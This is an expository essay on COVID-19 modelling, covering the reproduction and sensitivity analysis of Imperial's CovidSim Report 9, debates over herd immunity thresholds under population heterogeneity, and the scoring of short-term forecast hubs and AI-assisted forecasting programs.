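The Imperial team did not release the original code, but it produced a cleaned-up public version with help from Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative. The input files, which Imperial deposited as Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*, have a certificate from CODECHECK confirming that an outsider reran the program and reproduced its results.

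Two other groups also reproduced the report's results. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, obtained exactly the published results from the original version on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but not on a Linux machine. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), a team of physicists, used the public version for *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* and obtained essentially the same tables. Repeated runs with different random numbers differed by around 5% in total deaths and about five days in the date of the peak. These checks rule out the suspicion that the numbers came from a bug or a lucky run, but they don't show that the inputs were right.

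Edeling and colleagues tested how CovidSim's inputs affected its results. The program has 940 inputs, many of which, such as the vaccination settings, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the Imperial team, they picked 60 to explore and narrowed these to 19 that noticeably affected the results. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

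Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before cases isolated. The last two describe how people would respond to instructions, which nobody could have known in mid-March.

The results were also more uncertain than the inputs. Edeling and colleagues measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and found that the program tripled it in one scenario and doubled it in the other. Exponential growth magnifies uncertainty in any epidemic model. It also skews the errors upward, because a growth rate that is slightly too high adds more deaths than one that is too low by the same amount removes. In the scenario for which Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths, the 3,000 runs averaged almost double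 that, and a few gave five or six times as many.

So a single number such as 8,700 looked far more precise than it was. But Edeling and colleagues tested only suppression scenarios, and the threefold magnification of uncertainty has little bearing on the projection of 510,000 deaths, which would only double if the fatality rate doubled.

Rice and colleagues drew attention to a strange result in Report 9, that adding school and university closures to the best mitigation policy increased total deaths. The policy prevented about 49% of deaths without the closures but only 29% to 32% with them, a difference of roughly 90,000 to 100,000 lives.

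In their reruns, the mitigation measures last three months, with a fourth month of distancing for the over-70s. Closing schools suppresses the first wave so well that most people are still susceptible when the measures end. A second wave then starts among the young and reaches the old just as they stop shielding. Without the closures, more of the immunity comes from infections among the young, who rarely die.

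This finding holds only if the measures end on schedule and no vaccine arrives in time. Rice and colleagues stated the second condition, but their summary for readers, that school closures would "result in more overall deaths", was easy to quote without it. One expert commenting through the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply such statements to the wave then under way, in which universities seemed to be hot spots. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, two months after the paper was published.

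### Would people have carried on as normal?

Ferguson and colleagues did not expect the unmitigated scenario to happen. They introduced it by calling the absence of controls and spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely", and wrote elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. It is therefore unfair to accuse them of expecting it. A better objection is that every policy was measured against an outcome nobody expected.

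*Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) adds voluntary caution to the SIR model by letting people keep their distance, at some personal sacrifice, while the virus is common. The epidemic is smaller than in the ordinary model, but it always reaches the herd immunity threshold, because people relax as infections disappear and the virus can return until enough of them are immune. With an R0 of 2.4, between 58% and 88% of people are eventually infected. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, that means about 340,000 to 514,000 British deaths, so voluntary caution prevents at most about a third of the deaths.

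Voluntary cuts in contact also slow the epidemic, which may matter more. At the 38,000 infections a day that critical care could cope with, it would take nearly three years to infect 58% of the population, and a vaccine would have arrived long before then. The main disagreement is over whether people would have cut their contacts by more than half, without being told to, before the hospitals filled up. If so, the unmitigated scenario was irrelevant and the legal order may have added little. If they would have reacted late or only slightly, Report 9's comparison was about right.

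In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026), Pant, Lalovic and colleagues tested the constant-behaviour assumption on deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. They fitted an SEIR model with constant transmission and three versions in which transmission falls as daily deaths rise. In the simplest of these, transmission is multiplied by exp(−ζ × daily deaths), where ζ measures how strongly people react to deaths. If ζ is 0.05 and 50 people are dying each day, transmission drops to 8% of its normal level, then recovers as deaths decline.

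The versions with changing behaviour fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places, and a statistical comparison also favoured them in at least 18. Deaths usually rose fast and fell slowly, but the constant-behaviour model's curves fell too quickly. That model also gave a lower R0 in every place, by a median of 1.26, and a larger epidemic, by about three percentage points. When Pant and colleagues repeated the exercise on artificial data with known answers, the constant-behaviour model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the size of the epidemic.

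The first error arises because the constant model has to describe the whole wave with one transmission rate, which ends up between the high rate at the start and the low rate after people had reacted. Report 9 largely avoids this error because its R0 came from early growth in Wuhan, although that R0 also turned out to be too low. The second error matches what critics say about the projection of 510,000 deaths. Pant and colleagues prove that, for the same R0, models of this type never predict more infections when people react than when they don't.

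But three percentage points is a small difference, and the study lets the fatality rate take almost any value. New York was one of the two places where constant transmission fitted better, and in that model deaths can fall only because the virus runs out of people to infect. If R0 was 2.4, 88% of the state's 19.5 million people would have caught the virus, and 31,000 deaths by late June would mean a fatality rate of about 0.2%. Rice and colleagues put the real rate at around 1%. As with plague in Bombay, the model fits the curve but its explanation is almost certainly wrong. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that New Yorkers changed their behaviour a great deal.

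The study also can't separate people's own caution from their obedience to orders, a limitation noted in the paper. It is good evidence that behaviour changed and that models should allow for this, but it doesn't show how Britons would have behaved without government intervention.

### The suppression scenarios and the deaths that followed

Almost 227,000 people in the UK died of COVID-19 between March 2020 and May 2023, according to the BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?* (2024). Every suppression policy simulated in Report 9 led to 120,000 deaths or fewer over two years. Even if a third of the real deaths came after the first two years, about 150,000 people would have died in those two years. The simulation left out Northern Ireland, but it has less than 3% of the UK population and can't explain the gap.

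Report 9's two-year death totals assumed that restrictions would follow an automatic threshold of critical care cases. The government never adopted one, and the country had long periods with looser rules than the simulated ones, so comparing those totals with actual deaths is a poor test of the model. The first few weeks are a fairer test, because most people who died by early April had caught the virus before the lockdown. Rice and colleagues, who set their reruns to match the real death toll, used about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. That exceeds the two-year total of 8,700 in the scenario with the earliest threshold and an R0 of 2.4, so the low figures in the table were out of reach when the lockdown began.

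Rice and colleagues found that the program matched recorded deaths well once they raised R0 to between 3.0 and 3.5 and started the epidemic earlier. They defended the original values as the best available in early March, and admitted that changing other inputs might have fitted the data too. Their best fit implied that about 10% of people had caught the virus in the first wave, while antibody surveys at the time suggested about 5%.

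Report 9 underestimated R0, which made suppression look easier than it was. The error hardly affected the case for choosing suppression, since a more infectious virus would have overwhelmed hospitals sooner.

### How much the report decided

Edeling and colleagues credit CovidSim with an important role in the government's shift from herd immunity to suppression. Critics of the lockdown agree that the model was influential, but regret its influence. According to UnHerd (2025), the advice the government received in mid-March about an enormous loss of life came from Imperial's models.

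The timing partly supports the view that Report 9 led to the lockdown. The government announced its first restrictions, which were advisory, on the day the report came out. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy for some weeks, and Imperial had been giving simulation results to government advisers since February. But the report did not model the lockdown that followed. Its "social distancing" measure cut contacts at work by only a quarter, and the team described its strongest package of measures as short of a complete lockdown, which would also stop people going to work.

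In the week between the two announcements, the news from hospitals probably mattered more. According to a chronology of official advice in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the government's chief scientific adviser warned ministers on 18 March that London's intensive care units would be full in two to three weeks without further measures. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, advised that nobody yet knew how well people were following Monday's advice. He added that the government could not wait for case numbers to show the effect, but that data on compliance, on which the modelling depended, could come sooner.

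On 20 March the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, put the doubling time of intensive care cases at three to five days in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), and noted that such rapid growth suggested a higher reproduction number. It thought London would very probably run out of intensive care capacity by the end of the month, even if new measures began that day. The capacity forecast was a short extrapolation from observed admissions and didn't depend on assumptions about how people would behave over the next year.

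Five days later SPI-M-O based its planning scenarios on models from Warwick and from Exeter and Bristol, as well as Imperial's. The Exeter and Bristol model had a lower R0 and produced a longer, flatter epidemic. So Report 9 probably did a good deal to end the mitigation strategy, but much less to set the date of the lockdown.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on these decisions in November 2025. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the response was often ["too little, too late"](UK Covid-19 Inquiry) and that lockdown became inevitable only because governments had failed to act earlier.

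Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, mostly praised the modelling. She found that SAGE, the emergency committee of scientists to which SPI-M-O reported, had worked well and given high-quality advice under intense pressure. Her criticisms concern which scientists gave the advice and what the government asked them. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told her that epidemiologists from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated SPI-M-O, and that a broader group would have given more robust advice.

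John Edmunds, who sat on the committee, said it had been slow to model lockdowns in detail. He had been unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable, so the modellers spent less time on them in early March than they should have. This helps explain why Report 9 examined so many partial measures and not the policy that the government adopted a week later. Hallett recommends that governments tell their advisers their aims and keep a register of experts from a wider range of fields.

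Hallett also heard that the modellers had worked apart from behavioural scientists. SPI-M-O's co-chair, Graham Medley, described its links with their committee as "non-existent initially". The behavioural scientists might have helped with the inputs that Edeling and colleagues later found to matter most, such as how far people would reduce their contacts and how soon they would isolate. Hallett was concerned to learn that modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working separately during the 2022 mpox outbreak.

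## Herd immunity to COVID-19: adding variation between people

The harm from letting COVID-19 spread depended partly on how many people had to catch it before infections would fall without restrictions. If R0 is 2.5, the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is 60%, or about 39 million people in Great Britain. From April 2020, several groups of modellers argued that this was too high because the formula treats everyone as identical, and that the real figure might be 43%, 20% or even 10%. If 10% was right, the epidemic was nearly over in parts of Europe by that summer. The mathematics is sound, but the lowest figures depended on a quantity that nobody could estimate from the data available in 2020.

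### Why differences between people lower the threshold

The 60% figure is correct if the immune people are a random sample of the population, but infection doesn't happen at random. A barman who talks to 100 customers a night will probably catch the virus early, while a pensioner with few visitors may never catch it. Once people like the barman have recovered, those still susceptible are harder to infect on average, and they infect fewer others if they do catch the virus.

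Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2022) derive the size of this effect in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*. Each person has a susceptibility x, which averages 1 across the population, so someone with an x of 2 catches the virus at twice the average rate. The chance that a person is still susceptible at a given time is exp(−xk), where k is the total exposure so far. People with a high x therefore leave the susceptible group fastest, and the average x of those who remain falls.

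The result is simplest if x follows a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves in which most people are below average and a few are far above it. The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much people differ. When a share S of the population is still susceptible, their average susceptibility has dropped to S^(CV²), so that:

Re = R0 × S × S^(CV²) = R0 × S^(1 + CV²)

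Setting Re to 1 gives the threshold:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

With a CV of 1, the most susceptible fifth of the population accounts for about half of all susceptibility. If R0 is 2.5, the herd immunity threshold is then 37%. At that point 63% of people are still susceptible, but on average they are 63% as susceptible as the population was at the start, so the reproduction number is 2.5 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 1.

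If people differ in their number of contacts instead, the effect is stronger, because those with many contacts both catch the virus more easily and infect more people. The CV² in the formula becomes 2CV².

| CV | Threshold if people differ in susceptibility | Threshold if people differ in contacts | Total infected with no control measures, if people differ in susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 89% |
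| 0.5 | 52% | 46% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 10% | 29% |

Even with variation between people, a vaccination campaign that reaches people at random would still have to immunize 60% of the population, because it would not target the people most likely to catch and spread the virus.

### Two ways to choose the amount of variation

Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, chose the amount of variation themselves. They divided the population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey, and split each age group by social activity. Half of each group had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts, and a quarter had twice as many. They described these proportions as arbitrary.

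In their model, restrictions cut everyone's contacts by the same factor from the start of the epidemic until it ends. The threshold is the share of people infected under restrictions just loose enough that no second wave follows when they are lifted. For an R0 of 2.5, it was 56% with age groups alone, 46% with activity groups alone and 43% with both. At the 43% threshold, 78% of the most active teenagers had been infected, compared with 15% of the least active people over 60.

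The activity groups have a CV of about 0.48. For that value, the gamma formula for contacts gives 46%, the same as the model with activity groups alone. The exact shape of the distribution therefore seems to matter much less than the CV. Britton and colleagues had picked their distribution for convenience, and they asked readers to treat 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate. The editors of *Science*, which published the paper, were less careful and wrote in their summary that herd immunity "can be achieved" at an infection rate of about 40%.

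Gabriela Gomes of the University of Strathclyde and her colleagues tried to infer the variation between people from the course of the epidemic. Their preprint *Herd immunity thresholds for SARS-CoV-2 estimated from unfolding epidemics* (Aguas, Corder and colleagues, updated November 2020) fitted models to daily cases in Belgium and England up to June and July. They had to estimate R0, the CV, the strength of the restrictions and the speed at which people resumed contact, all from the same curve.

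With variation included, the model gave a coefficient of variation (CV) of 3.9 and a herd immunity threshold of 10–11% for Belgium, and a CV of about 1.5 and a threshold of 25–27% for England. Without variation, it gave thresholds of 73% and 63%. After adding regional estimates for Spain and Portugal, Aguas and colleagues put the typical threshold at 10–20%. They expected the epidemic to be "mostly resolved" in Belgium and England by the end of 2020. At the top of their range, a fifth of the population would account for 94% of infections.

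### The Oxford paper

A paper from the University of Oxford had already run into the same kind of trouble. On 26 March 2020, three days after the British government told people to stay at home, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues, in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, estimated how many people had already caught the virus. They used an SIR model with homogeneous mixing but supposed that only a small share of the population was at risk of severe disease. About 14% of those at-risk people would die if they caught it. They fitted the model to British deaths from 5 to 19 March, and three versions matched the data closely:

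| Share of population at risk | R0 | Deaths per 100,000 infections | Share of UK population infected by 19 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 140 | 36% |
| 1% | 2.75 | 140 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 14 | 68% |

They all fit because the number of deaths depends only on the product of the share at risk, 14%, and the share of people who had caught the virus about 17 days earlier. If the share at risk is ten times smaller, ten times as many infections produce the same deaths. With an R0 of 2.25 and an infectious period of 4.5 days, infections grow tenfold in about eight days. The model can therefore fit the same deaths with the smaller share at risk by starting the epidemic about a week earlier, and nobody knew exactly when the virus had arrived. The share at risk and the share infected could not be estimated separately, just as the death rate and the number of susceptible people could not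 be in Norwich in 1819.

Headlines at the time declared that half of Britain might have been infected (*Coronavirus exposes the problems and pitfalls of modelling*). James Wood, a Cambridge infection researcher, said the paper was "open to gross over-interpretation by others" (AFP's *British study shows unknowns of COVID-19 spread* (2020)). José Lourenço replied that the results "are not forecasts" but examples of how far the epidemic might have gone, and that only mass antibody testing could confirm them (One Health Poultry Hub's *Hub disease modellers' findings reinforce urgent need for reliable immunity read-outs*). His colleague Paul Klenerman called 68% exposure the most extreme result and said that, at the other extreme, only a tiny proportion had been exposed.

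This is a fair account of the method, and the paper's full title includes a call for antibody surveys. But according to its abstract, the epidemics in Britain and Italy "have already led to the accumulation of significant levels of herd immunity". In all three British scenarios it described in detail, more than a third of the population had been infected, and the assumed death rate among infected people was less than a sixth of the 0.9% in Report 9.

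Death counts soon ruled out the 68% scenario. If only 0.1% of people were at risk, the virus would kill about 9,400 people in the UK even if everyone caught it, but about 15,600 had died by 9 April. The 36% scenario predicted too many deaths. Infections up to 19 March would have led to about 34,000 deaths by early April, and no lockdown could have prevented them because those people already had the virus. An intermediate scenario could have matched the deaths for a few more weeks.

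Antibody surveys were more decisive, suggesting that about 5% of people in Britain had caught the virus in the first wave. In Madrid, one of the worst-hit cities in Europe, just over 10% had antibodies in the second half of May, according to Britton and colleagues. Surveys miss some infections, and Ricardo Aguas and others later argued that true exposure was considerably higher. But for 36% to be right, the British surveys would have had to miss about six in seven infections.

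### Immunity or caution

A blood test can show who has had the virus, but not how much people differ in their risk of catching it. Gomes's group had to infer this from how fast the epidemic slowed, which happened both because people were becoming immune and because they were avoiding each other. In a model with variation in contacts, Re is R0 × c × S^(1 + 2CV²), where c is the level of transmission compared with normal times. Deaths and cases give a rough estimate of Re, but they don't show how much of its fall came from a lower c and how much from immunity.

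Suppose R0 is 3, 7% of people have caught the virus, and Re has dropped to 0.8. Two very different explanations fit:

| | No variation | CV of 1.5 in contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in Re from immunity | 7% | 33% |
| Reduction in transmission from caution and restrictions | 71% | 60% |
| Herd immunity threshold | 67% | 18% |

To choose between them, a modeller needs to know whether people had cut transmission by 71% or by 60%. The estimated threshold depends almost entirely on this figure, which a modeller can't work out from the death curve.

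The group's later work best demonstrates how much the estimated threshold depends on assumptions. In *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2*, Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) fitted their models to deaths in England and Scotland up to 1 July 2020, under two assumptions about what happened after the first lockdown. If transmission stayed at its lockdown level until July, the threshold was 34% (95% interval 25% to 57%). If people were instead returning to normal at a rate that would take 120 days, it was 15% (12% to 17%). The intervals don't overlap, although the data and the rest of the model were the same.

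The second version fitted first-wave deaths better, but that did not make its estimate of the herd immunity threshold reliable. When Gomes and colleagues extended the data to February 2021, they estimated a threshold of 25–29%, well above the earlier 15%.

Gomes and colleagues argue that the data at least favour variation between people over no variation, since their models without it fitted far worse. Friston, Costello and Pillay (2020), in *‘Dark matter’, second waves and epidemiological modelling*, also reported overwhelming evidence for variation, based on the first waves in ten countries. But these comparisons depend on how the model represents caution. Gomes and colleagues let transmission fall and recover in straight lines. When they tied it to an index of government restrictions instead, all the models fitted worse, and the advantage of including variation, on their measure of fit,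 shrank by about four fifths. A model without variation but with a more flexible account of behaviour might have fitted as well as the models with it.

Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, call the effect of variation "almost impossible to measure or quantify". They show that variation in susceptibility has the same effect in a model as assuming that part of the population was immune from the start. Prior immunity is therefore a third possible explanation for the same slowdown.

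### Measuring the variation directly

Measuring the variation without using data from the epidemic would avoid this problem. No one seems to have done this for susceptibility, but contacts are easier to measure. Researchers have asked people in many countries to write down everyone they met in a day, and Gomes and colleagues reviewed 20 sets of these diaries. The CV ranged from 0.7 to 1.5, with an average of 0.9. Their own estimate from the death curves, 1.1, falls within this range. The diaries therefore support the 2022 paper, but they give much less support to the Belgian figure of 3.9.

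Counting contacts on a single day exaggerates the lasting differences between people, since someone who met 50 people at a wedding on Saturday may meet three on Monday. In a Belgian survey that covered two days for each person, the CV was 1.4 and 1.6 on the separate days but 1.1 for the average of the two. Over months it would presumably be lower still. Dividing people only by age gives a CV below 1.1 in every survey, but this is too low because it leaves out lasting differences between people of the same age.

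*Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2020) raised the main theoretical objection to the low thresholds, which is that people's social activity changes over time. The first wave infects the people who are most sociable at the time, so it slows early. Over the following months, some of them become less sociable and others take their place, many of whom are still susceptible. The early protection therefore wears off even if nobody loses immunity. Because of this, a peak in infections does not show that a population has reached herd immunity, and Tkachenko and colleagues warned in August 2020 that later waves "can and will emerge". Britton and colleagues had noted that their own model left out changes in activity levels and that the effect of these changes was unknown.

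### The later waves

In the same month, experts at a Brazilian webinar were more optimistic. They thought data from the state of Amazonas supported a herd immunity threshold of about 20%, according to Agência FAPESP. In January 2021 a second wave overwhelmed the hospitals of Manaus, the state capital. England's second wave began in the autumn of 2020, and despite two further lockdowns, more than 1,200 people died there on the worst day in January.

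New variants only partly explain the failure of the low threshold estimates. Gomes and colleagues report that the alpha variant, which spread up to 30% more easily, caused the January peak in England, and that the thresholds in their 2020 work applied only to the original virus. But they also report that a second wave had already started before alpha emerged, presumably because of the season. Thresholds that held only in summer would have been of little use for policy.

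The 2022 paper covered only England and Scotland, and it dropped the claim of 10–20%. Its figure for England, 25–27%, was almost the same as the group's earlier one. It added estimates of 30–33% for alpha and 36–40% for delta, the still more infectious variant that followed. Gomes and colleagues rejected Tkachenko's objection because fits to one wave and to two waves gave similar estimates. This reply is weak, because changing a single assumption moved the one-wave estimate from 34% to 15%. The group conceded that its very narrow intervals, such as 26.6% to 27.1% for England, might suggest overconfidence.

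The estimated threshold also depended on the fatality rate, which was fixed at 0.9%. A lower rate would imply that more people had caught the virus, which would raise the estimate.

The summer of 2021 provided better evidence for the models with variation. England lifted most of its restrictions by 19 July, and the models without variation projected a wave about ten times larger than the models with it did. England recorded 26,129 deaths between February and November, and after allowing for vaccination, only the models with variation came close to that total. Matching it required transmission to be 23–41% above its original level. Delta was about 80% more infectious than the original virus, so people must still have been more careful than in 2019. If they were even more careful than the models with variation implied, a model without variation could match the deaths too.

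A blogger reviewed the Gomes and Britton papers in *R and the Herd*, with a subtitle suggesting that community immunity might be near. The blogger deleted the review in October 2022 and wrote, "Turns out everyone (including me) was wrong."

### What remains valid

That verdict is too harsh on the theory, because as long as some people stay more exposed or more susceptible than others, infection produces herd immunity with fewer people immune than random vaccination does. *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023) lists several later studies that reached the same conclusion for COVID-19 and, more recently, for mpox. Models without variation also exaggerate the size of an uncontrolled epidemic for a given R0. Gomes and colleagues estimate that the original virus would have killed 225,000 people in England with no control measures, compared with 460,000 in the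 model without variation. If they are right, Report 9's projection for Britain was about twice as high as it should have been, but an uncontrolled epidemic would still have been a catastrophe.

It was a mistake to treat the herd immunity threshold as the point where infections stop. With an R0 of 2.5 and a CV of 1, an uncontrolled epidemic peaks when 37% of people have been infected but eventually infects 60%. Immunity to COVID-19 also fades, and new variants get around it. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 with waning immunity in the UK population* gives a formula for the share of people infected in the long run if immunity wears off and everyone mixes evenly. With an R0 of 2.5, five days of infectiousness and immunity that lasts a year on average, about 0.8% of the population is infectious at any time, and infections continue indefinitely at roughly 60 a year for every 100 people.

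## Short-term forecasts and scenarios scored against what happened

Several versions of a model can often fit an epidemic's past equally well, as the arguments over herd immunity showed. Publicly predicting the next few weeks is a harder test. CDC has run such a test for influenza since the winter of 2013–14, in a yearly contest called FluSight. In April 2020 it set up a similar project for COVID-19, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

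### How a forecast hub works

In a forecast hub, many teams predict the same quantities in the same format by the same weekly deadline. For COVID-19, each team predicted how many deaths every US state would report in each of the next four weeks. Each prediction consisted of 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% prediction interval.

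The hub added two models of its own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline predicted that next week's number would be the same as last week's, with a margin of uncertainty taken from past week-to-week changes. A team's model that could not beat the baseline was no more useful than reading the latest number off a chart. The ensemble combined all the teams' forecasts. From late July 2020 it took the median of the teams' values at each quantile, so a few extreme forecasts had little effect on it.

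Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's intervals. A team could capture every outcome by predicting between zero and a million deaths every week, so hubs rely mainly on the weighted interval score (WIS), which also penalizes wide intervals. Lower scores are better. The score for one interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is four times the distance of the miss for a 50% interval and 40 times for a 95% interval. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30, which scores 20 for the width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. The WIS is a weighted average of such scores over all of a team's intervals, together with the error of its median.

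These penalties give teams no reason to overstate or understate their uncertainty. Raising the top of a 95% interval by one death always adds one point to a team's penalty, and removes 40 points if the outcome turns out to be higher. The change lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval is meant to leave above its top.

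### Forecasts of deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the hub's own two, on their forecasts of deaths from late April 2020 to October 2021. They divided each model's WIS by the baseline's, after adjusting for how hard each team's set of forecasts was. Eighteen of the other 27 models did better than the baseline. The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and four of the others.

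| Model | Error relative to the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's hybrid model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% |

IHME's hybrid model, which replaced the bell curves of March 2020, performed respectably by this measure, but its intervals were still much too narrow. By contrast, the model in the last row had coverage close to the baseline's but three times the total error, presumably because some of its forecasts were very far off.

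The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one that beat the baseline in every state and territory. Ensembles had already beaten single models for influenza, for dengue and in a contest on simulated Ebola outbreaks. A health department needs this reliability because it can't know in advance which team's forecast will be best in a given week.

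Accuracy fell quickly as teams forecast further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead, error at 20 weeks was roughly three to four times the error at one week. The teams' advantage over the baseline grew, however. Only 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, but 19 did at four weeks. The baseline assumes that nothing will change, which works well for a week but badly for a month, so the models had more room to improve on it at four weeks. Most of the growth in error at long distances came from forecasts that were too low, because the teams had not allowed enough for the possibility of a new wave.

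The worst failures came when trends changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Taking the median of the teams' forecasts probably contributes to these failures. If five of 15 teams forecast a sharp rise and the other ten expect the current trend to continue, the median forecast won't show the rise.

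Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only at turning points would reward a model that predicts a dramatic change every week and is occasionally right.

### Forecasts of cases

Forecasts of cases would be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because a rise in cases comes first and leaves more time to act. They were also much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them and found that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 for the country as a whole. (Their abstract states that most models beat it, but their results don't bear this out.)

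Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most of the people who will die in the next two or three weeks have already tested positive. Case forecasters have to predict infections that haven't happened yet, which depend on new variants, the weather and how careful people will be. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues looked at assumed any change in behaviour during the forecast period.

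In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the next week contained the reported number of cases in fewer than half of the states and territories. The same thing happened as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks.

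The baseline did so well partly because its prediction intervals better reflected its uncertainty. It always predicted a flat line, which was wrong whenever cases were rising or falling, but it put wide intervals around that line, while most teams put narrow intervals around trends that were also wrong. One model, LNQ-ens1, outperformed the ensemble on most measures, and its intervals contained the actual case counts about as often as they should have. Its team combined three machine-learning models and adjusted their weights by hand every week. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so we don't know how well the method would have performed in the hardest months to forecast.

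### Influenza and other winter infections

Influenza comes back nearly every winter, so forecasters can learn from earlier seasons, as they could not with COVID-19. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 review by a CDC team, covers ten seasons of FluSight, from 2014–15 to 2024–25 with a gap for the first pandemic winter. Some FluSight models are mechanistic and represent people infecting one another, as the SIR model does. Others are statistical and extend patterns in past counts, and the rest use machine learning or mix the approaches. No type was consistently the most accurate. Statistical models generally did better up to 2020, while teams were forecasting the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. Since then teams have forecast hospital admissions, and there has been no consistent difference. Cramer and colleagues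 likewise found both mechanistic and statistical models among the best forecasters of COVID-19 deaths.

For forecasts a few weeks ahead, models that represent how infection spreads have no consistent advantage over models that don't, and their false assumptions don't seem to make the forecasts much worse. Over so short a period, a forecast depends mostly on the current count and its growth rate, which both kinds of model take from the same data.

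The CDC ensemble was among the best FluSight forecasts every year. Hines and colleagues also found that teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. This may be because teams improve with practice or because weaker teams drop out.

The old problems persist in recent flu forecasts. In the 2023–24 season, coverage was lowest on 30 December, at the peak in hospital admissions, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. Carnegie Mellon's Delphi forecasting group noted in its *season summary 2025* that most models had poor 95% coverage in 2024–25, probably because their intervals were too narrow. In February 2026 CDC combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups and predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 flu admissions nationally for the week ending 28 February, less than three weeks ahead. The upper figure is almost six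 times the lower one. CDC also warned in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* that accuracy had dropped during rapid changes that winter.

ECDC runs RespiCast, a European hub started in 2023, where teams forecast flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries. In most countries and weeks of the first two winters, the hub's ensemble beat both the individual models and a baseline that repeated the last observed value. Its prediction intervals were fairly reliable but tended to be too narrow, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026). The ensemble did relatively worse in some weeks, probably in part because fewer teams had submitted forecasts.

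### Machine learning and programs written by AI

Influpaint, a machine-learning model from a group at the University of North Carolina, adapts a technique for filling in missing parts of a picture. It uses the weeks of the flu season that have already happened to generate the rest. In the 2023–24 FluSight season it ranked 24th of 27 models on average WIS, and its 90% intervals contained only 72% of outcomes. After its developers improved the training data and the method, it was among the top models in 2024–25 (*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026)).

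A general forecasting model with no built-in knowledge of disease can also do well. Chronos-2 was trained on many kinds of time series, and its developers gave it only past infection rates from the RespiCast data. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model roughly matched the RespiCast ensemble at short horizons and beat it at longer ones, especially for acute respiratory infections. The strength of that result depends on whether the model used only the figures available to the human teams at the time, an issue that proved decisive for a better-known system.

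Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes forecasting programs. A language model rewrites a program to try to improve its score, ERA runs the new version, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested it on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a program based on data from the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, against 29 for CDC's ensemble. ERA also rebuilt eight of the human teams' methods from their short public descriptions, and six of its versions scored better than the originals.

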